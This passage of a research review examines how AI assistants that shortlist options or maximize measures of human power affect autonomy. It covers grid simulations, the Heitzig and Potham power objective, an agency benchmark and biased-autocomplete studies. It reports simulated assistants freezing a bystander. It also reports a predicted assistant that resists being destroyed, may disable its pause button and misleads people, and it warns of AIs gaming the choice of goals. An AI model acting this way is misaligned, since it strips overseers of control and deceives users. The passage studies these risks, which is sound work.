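The simulations took place on grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander were simulated people who each walked to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them reached theirs. The assistant either maximized the user's effective empowerment or tried to guess the user's goal and help the user reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

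| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Guessing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. In the last row, the assistant that guessed goals often froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to identify. The assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculations already treated those movements as random.

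Bystanders lost control in several ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the simulation. Another arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In some layouts the bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

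The last case counts as a loss only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which will sometimes move the box and free the bystander by accident. With no assistant, the bystander would have been just as trapped. Some of the losses in the table may therefore be failures to help rather than harm, though freezing someone or blocking their goal clearly is harm. The percentages also don't show how large the losses were, and a 25-square grid with walls and boxes leaves less room to move than most real workplaces.

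One remedy is to make the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone who pays for an assistant may not accept that. In a sum, a large gain for one person can also offset another person's loss of their last option.

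### Counting goals, and sharing power fairly

A measure of power based on goals could avoid both the useless switches and the problem of simple addition. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes one for AI systems that affect many people. The AI system considers a wide range of goals that people might have, without trying to work out what anyone actually wants. It then calculates its objective in four steps.

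First, it estimates each person's capability *C* for each goal. This is the chance that they would reach the goal if they tried, reduced somewhat if reaching it would take a long time. The estimate uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes.

Second, it combines a person's capabilities into their individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum is over all the goals. Because ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. If ζ is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone with four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

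Third, it combines everyone's individual power into the power of the whole group at that moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum is over people, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 1, a person who can reach n goals without fail adds 1/n to the sum.

| Goals Ana can reach | Goals Ben can reach | Individual powers added together | Group power P |
|---|---|---|---|
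| 4 | 4 | 4.0 bits | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 bits | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 11.0 bits | 0.997 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.00 |

The formula ranks the first row highest, whereas simple addition would rank the last row highest, even though Ana has no choice there. Under the formula, if Ana goes from four options to two, no number of extra options for Ben can fully make up for it.

The fourth step looks ahead. For each way the future could go, the system adds up 2^(−ηP) over time, giving less weight to later moments, and then averages over the possible futures:

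L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here *u* is the number of steps into the future, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later moments lose weight. The positive numbers η and ρ (rho) penalize periods and futures in which people have little power. The system is more likely to choose actions that raise L than actions that don't, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham recommend this restraint because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI system that maximized it might sacrifice those aspects.

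They derive most of the formulas from axioms, as Pattanaik and Xu did for menus. One axiom is that a goal nobody can reach adds no power, and another is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total.

The protection for the weakest has a limit that depends on ξ. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for *k* other people can't justify taking away someone's last choice between two options, as long as those people also started with two options and *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1. If ξ is 1, this guarantee holds against the gains of only one other person. With three people who have two options each, the system would then score higher if it took away one person's choice and gave the other two eight options each. Protecting one person against the gains of a city of a million would require a ξ of about 20.

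### What such an assistant would do

The model predicts that an assistant would offer a limited number of options. If people never made mistakes, a longer menu would always give them more power, but people choosing from a long menu are more likely to pick something they didn't want. Heitzig and Potham show that the best length is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β (beta) indicates how reliably the person picks what they want. The table applies their model to someone with a β of 2, with ζ also set to 2.

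| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 71% | 2.00 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 3.32 bits | 1.02 bits |

The best menu has six options, but this person would get what they wanted only 60% of the time. Many people would surely prefer four options and fewer mistakes, and a larger ζ would shorten the menu. The right value depends on the situation, since picking the wrong film matters much less than picking the wrong drug.

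The assistant would also ask people to confirm their instructions. In an example where people make a mistake 10% of the time, one confirmation raises the chance that they get what they intended, adjusted for delay, from 89% to 96%. A second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the extra wait. If the assistant could make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, it would make them, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The measure also handles the lift's wrongly wired buttons, since accurate labels increase people's power under this measure but not their empowerment.

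One less attractive prediction is that the assistant would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might even disable the pause button if its help made a large difference or if it expected people to press the button often. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour when false beliefs would help them reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these behaviours are undesirable, because the assistant would adopt them only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But the formula gives every goal the same weight, and many people would value being able to get rid of an assistant above a long list of other options.

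### What researchers have tested

The evidence that such an assistant would behave well is mostly mathematical. The only experiment is in an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). A simulated robot and person shared a small grid, and a locked door stood between the person and the goal. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

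The robot moved aside without being instructed to, which is a nice result. But the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't test whether the objective shares power fairly between people, its main addition to earlier work. It also didn't test menus, confirmations or pause buttons. Heitzig and Potham call for trials with real people in large environments, and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

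Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since compared the measures in 1,000 random simulated environments. They made every outcome a possible goal and mislabelled nothing, which should have helped the measures agree. But empowerment and individual power still ranked pairs of situations in opposite orders about a fifth of the time. So the choice between them could matter outside specially constructed examples.

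Individual power also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which goals count. In the example with the switches, an assistant that maximizes individual power avoids the useless board only because patterns of switches aren't on the list of goals. If every pattern were a goal, the person could reach 64 of them in three turns, and the assistant would choose the board too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system could exploit the choice of goals to get a high score, and they don't consider any of the measures they studied a safe objective by itself.

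Combining the two approaches is one way to give useful goals more weight. Du and colleagues suggest this for their assistants, and Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which the system starts with no assumptions about what a person wants and gradually gives more weight to the goals that the person's behaviour makes likely. The result would resemble Kreps's measure of flexibility, which weights options by how likely someone is to want them. It would also bring back some of the risk that the assistants in Du and colleagues' grid encountered, because a system that is confident about the wrong goal gives little weight to keeping the right one within reach.

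## Which measures separate helpful narrowing from loss of autonomy?

No single measure separates helpful narrowing from loss of autonomy. Comparing what people choose with and without an AI system shows whether narrowing helped them. Whether it reduced their autonomy depends on whether they can still find the options they would have wanted, whether the list reflects their aims, and whether they would accept the list if they knew how the system had made it. Researchers can test all of these, but the studies of AI shortlists and advice described so far each cover only some of them. People's reports of how free they felt are weak evidence by themselves, because people often don't notice when an AI system has influenced them.

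### A better choice from a list without the best option

Suppose someone is choosing one of 20 flats. By their own standards the best is worth 10 points, but searching is tiring, so alone they would take one worth 6. An AI system shortlists four flats, the best of which is worth 8, and they take that one. They are 2 points better off, although they never consider the flat worth 10.

A choice can fall short because the AI left out the best option or because the person chose badly from what remained:

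value of the choice = best available − loss from exclusion − loss from choosing badly

Alone, the person gets 10 − 0 − 4 = 6. With the list, they get 10 − 2 − 0 = 8. The list helps because the loss it removes (4) is larger than the loss it adds (2).

Other lists of the same length could have very different effects.

| | Flats on the list | Best flat on the list | Flat the person picks | Gain over choosing alone |
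|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 4 | 10 | 7 | +1 |
| List 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | +2 |
| List 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

If the flats on each list differ from each other by the same amount, all three lists have the same number of options, effective number and mean distance, so none of these measures distinguishes the harmful list from the two helpful ones. List 1 keeps the best flat, but the person doesn't recognize it as the best and gains less than they would from List 2.

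Two systems can have the same values in the table and still affect autonomy differently. Suppose both produce List 2. One left out the best flat because it misjudged the journey to work, but it shows all the flats it rejected further down the page. The other left out that flat because the landlord pays no commission, and it doesn't say so. The person ends up in the same flat with the same gain either way, but only the second system has steered them for someone else's benefit.

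### What the list leaves out, and the way back

The gain over the unaided baseline is the value of what people choose with AI minus the value of what they choose without it. A randomized experiment can estimate the average gain, but an average can hide large losses for a few people with unusual needs. Researchers also need a standard of value, which is easy to find in a game with a score but hard to find for films. If the AI has changed what people want, the ratings they give afterwards may favour its picks.

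A second test is whether the shortened list still includes the option that is best by the person's own standards. Researchers can ask people to rate every option, with good information and plenty of time, and then check whether their favourite is on the list. The size of any loss matters more than whether one occurs, since losing a flat rated 10 hardly matters if another rated 9.9 remains. However, a system that leaves nothing out passes this test while giving no help. And people's ratings may already reflect what they are used to seeing, like those of the farmer who stopped wanting to be a doctor.

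Excluding options does less harm when people can easily recover them. The recovery cost is the time, effort or money this takes. In the example, the best flat is worth 2 points more than the one the person took, so it is worth recovering if the recovery cost is below 2 points. But the person doesn't know the flat exists. If they think there is a one-in-ten chance that the list is missing something 2 points better, they will expect to gain only 0.2 points by looking, so any recovery cost above that will stop them.

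A "show all" button can make excluded options seem easier to recover than they are. It takes a second to press, but it doesn't help people who have no reason to press it. To estimate how hard recovery is, researchers could ask some people to find a particular excluded option, then record how many succeed and how long they take. They could separately count how often other people look for excluded options without being asked.

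### Does the list follow the person's aims?

Researchers can test responsiveness by changing one detail of a request at a time. The commute should count for less if the person says they work from home, but the list should stay the same if a landlord offers the company a larger commission.

A system can pass this test and still serve people badly by following one stated aim too literally, as Cherep and colleagues' shopping agents did with expert recommendations. It could also pass by responding faithfully to an aim it had persuaded the person to adopt.

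*HumanAgencyBench* includes a related test as one of its six. Its developers define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They had GPT-4.1 write and select 500 messages from simulated users for each of six behaviours, and sent all 3,000 to 25 language models. OpenAI's o3 then scored each reply, starting from ten points and deducting for faults.

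| Behaviour | What the simulated user did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Put an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Included one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asked the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asked for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
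| Maintain social boundaries | Proposed a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Left out crucial information | 24.2% |

The last row matters most for shortlists. A model that doesn't ask about missing information has to guess, and its guess will probably suit a typical user. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on asking, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%.

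An overall score would hide important differences between measures. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and scored 59.5% for leaving important decisions to the user, but they had the lowest score of any developer's models for respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. Models from xAI scored 17.8% for leaving important decisions to the user and 52.0% for respecting unusual values. Newer versions don't reliably score higher. For example, Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%.

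The developers also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while a single person scored 0.32 against the average of the others. This is reassuring about o3 as a judge, but it also shows how much people disagree about what supports someone's agency.

Some of the scoring rules rest on disputable assumptions. For example, the developers acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question. They also advise against treating the scores as a target. The main limit is that the benchmark covers single replies to simulated users, so it measures what an assistant does but not how it affects real people's choices.

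### Asking people whether they felt free

Psychologists usually measure autonomy with questionnaires. *SHRIMP* (2026), a paper on planning tasks for robots, uses five statements that people rate from 1 to 5, including "The system let me do things my own way." *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how well an agent's behaviour seems to fit a person's values, goals and preferences. A person who sees only a shortlist can judge whether its items fit, but not what is missing.

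*Give Me a Choice* (2024) studied AI support that restricts people's options. Participants made ten decisions about a drone, and the researchers used a questionnaire to measure participants' sense of autonomy and recorded how often the drone avoided a crash. The study also included a final scenario in which every action led to a crash, so someone could feel free to choose and still have no good option.

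Questions about influence are especially hard to interpret. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people recommended exercises with help from an AI system and received a lower autonomy score if they said the AI had strongly influenced them. This scoring penalizes someone who knowingly follows excellent advice, but not someone whom the AI steers without their noticing.

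### Autocomplete with an opinion

Experiments with biased autocomplete suggest that people often don't notice such steering. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

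People whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for that side. Accepting text to finish quickly doesn't fully explain this, because they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the effect was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the post.

The assistants also shifted participants' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had written with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). The survey took place in the same session, so it doesn't show how long these changes lasted.

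Few people noticed that their assistant was taking a side. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

These answers are better evidence of whether people notice bias than of whether they notice influence. Everyone with an assistant had a biased one, since 86% of the complete sentences it suggested took the intended side. But a rise of 10 percentage points in the survey could mean that most people would have given the same answer anyway. The experiment shows only that the groups differed on average, so it can't identify which people were wrong when they said the assistant hadn't influenced them.

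Interviews help explain why people might overlook the assistant's influence. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write on the same question with a similarly one-sided assistant, then discussed a replay of the session with each person. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One denied that the AI had any influence on them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant.

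Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers could accept or reject the assistant's ideas but could not choose which ones they saw. The writers controlled the final text, but the assistant supplied many of the ideas they considered. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, because some writers went on to argue against it.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Essays written with either assistant covered a smaller area on a map of sentence embeddings than unaided essays did. Some of that narrowing was inevitable because each assistant argued for one side, so the result may not apply to ordinary autocomplete.

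The assistants supplied 31% of the text on average but saved only about 7.5% of the writing time. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers used unaided writers' pauses to estimate that those writers would have seen suggestions for only 72 seconds. People with AI therefore probably spent much of the extra time reading and judging suggestions, which left less time for their own ideas.

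Informed endorsement, which means accepting the AI's influence while knowing about it, is a better test than asking people whether they felt free. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), most people who wrote film reviews with biased suggestions said they had noticed no bias, and recognized it only when the researchers told them. Researchers could go further by showing people what the AI left out, explaining why, and letting them freely change their choice. This test can also mislead, because some people will stick with a choice they have grown attached to, and others may become suspicious of good advice.

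### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, looks for harm to autonomy in what people write to an AI system. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might send an AI-written public comment that doesn't express that concern.

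This definition doesn't depend on the number of options, so even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation. Losing a skill or deferring to someone else isn't necessarily disempowering either. For example, people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are not disempowered in this sense. The definition therefore covers something that option counts miss, but by itself it wouldn't detect a system that removed good options while leaving people clear about their values.

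The researchers used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A chat rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so they mostly rated the potential for harm. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

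Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, a person seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, a person seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. Such conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people may never return to the chat to express regret.

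User ratings were a poor indicator of harm. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief. Users can't mark a conversation down for misleading them until they realize that it did.

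The study is better at finding where autonomy may be at risk than at measuring how much AI reduces it. It doesn't compare the results with what people would have done without AI, and some might have sent a worse message on their own. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test of accuracy on a four-level scale. The results cover only Claude.ai, and other assistants may differ.

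### After the AI has gone, and across its users

Another test is how well people choose, and how many options they think of, after the AI is taken away. To estimate this, researchers need to give people an unaided task before and after they use the AI, and compare them with a group that never has it, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with students.

Researchers can trace an AI's influence more easily if they plant a recognizable pattern in its output. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a simulated medical diagnosis task and a fictitious AI that made a systematic error. One of its experiments tested whether people would repeat that error when they later worked alone, and another tested whether doing the task alone first would protect them. The same method could work for shortlists, by having an AI always leave out one kind of option and then checking whether people still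 overlook it without the AI.

A lasting effect of using AI isn't always a loss of autonomy. People may have learned something useful from the AI, or lost a skill they don't need. And someone who performs well alone may still have chosen badly every time they used the AI.

The tests so far each concern one person. The last test, correlation across users, measures how much more AI users' options or choices overlap than those of unaided people. The overlap also rises when everyone finds the right answer, so where answers can be right or wrong, it helps to count how often two people make the same mistake. As with the potato farmers, a high correlation isn't evidence that any member of the group has lost autonomy.

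### Three systems compared

The table applies the tests to three systems from earlier sections. "No figure" means that the study's main results don't include one.

| Test | Wildfire action sets | Personalized choice agent | Sepsis advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over unaided choices | About 30% fewer tiles lost | No figure for how much people liked the picks | No clear gain |
| Best option survives | No figure | No figure | Yes, every treatment stayed available |
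| Recovery cost | Players could see removed tiles but not select them | No figure | Low, since doctors could ignore the advice |
| Responds to the person's aims | Every player had the same goal | Mostly weak, since unusual taste seldom led to unusual picks | No figure |
| Awareness and endorsement | No figure | No figure | Written comments only |
| Ability after withdrawal | No figure | No figure | No figure |
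| Correlation across users | No figure | No figure | 7.7 different treatments per case without AI, no matching figure with it |

The system with the clearest gain is also the one that does not let people return to an excluded option. That may be acceptable in a game where the only aim is to save trees, but it would be much harder to defend for a patient who cares about side effects as well as survival.

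The sepsis column looks better than it should in one respect, because every treatment stayed available even though the AI's warnings may have kept doctors from considering some good ones. The doctors or their patients might also have had different priorities from the experts who rated the treatments. In written comments, 23 doctors whom the AI had told what to avoid said they would rather be told what to do. That preference about format doesn't show that they would endorse the AI's influence on their decisions.

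Researchers could fill some of the gaps with data they already have. Matz and colleagues know which titles each person picked, so they could count how many of those titles the agent also picked, and how often two people's agents picked the same titles. Sivaraman and colleagues gave each doctor one randomly selected case without AI. They could compare doctors who reached that case early with those who reached it late. This would be a rough test of what happens when AI is taken away, though a few cases with AI are probably not enough to change anyone's skills.

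### An experiment to fill the gaps

A single experiment could cover all the tests. Suppose people choose one of 60 weekend trips, with a chance of winning it. A few weeks earlier, they rate all 60 with full information, so the researchers know each person's favourite. The researchers then randomly assign people to see all 60 trips without AI, an AI shortlist of six with a button that reveals the rest, or a shortlist without the button.

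In both shortlist groups, the researchers keep the favourite on the list for half the people and remove it for the other half, again at random. This separates the effect of losing the favourite from the AI's other effects. Button presses show how many people look for what is missing. To measure responsiveness, the researchers can compare people's ratings of the trips on their own list with their ratings of the trips on a list the AI made for someone else.

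After choosing, everyone fills in an autonomy questionnaire. The researchers then show people in the shortlist groups which trips the AI left out and why, and let them switch. A month later, everyone chooses again, without AI, from a new set of trips. To measure correlation across users, the researchers compare how much people's choices overlap within each group, with the AI and a month later.

The most informative comparison is between people whose favourite was left off the shortlist and people whose favourite stayed on it. If both groups report feeling equally free, but many in the first group switch back to their favourite when they see it, the questionnaire failed to detect a real loss. If few switch, the shortlist probably did them little harm. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the opinion shifts in the autocomplete experiment, would take roughly 390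 people in each group.

Choosing a trip is low-stakes, and people may care more about excluded options when choosing a career or a treatment. Hiding the best treatment from real patients would be unethical, but researchers could hide it from doctors deciding written cases like those in the sepsis study, then reveal it and see which doctors change their minds.
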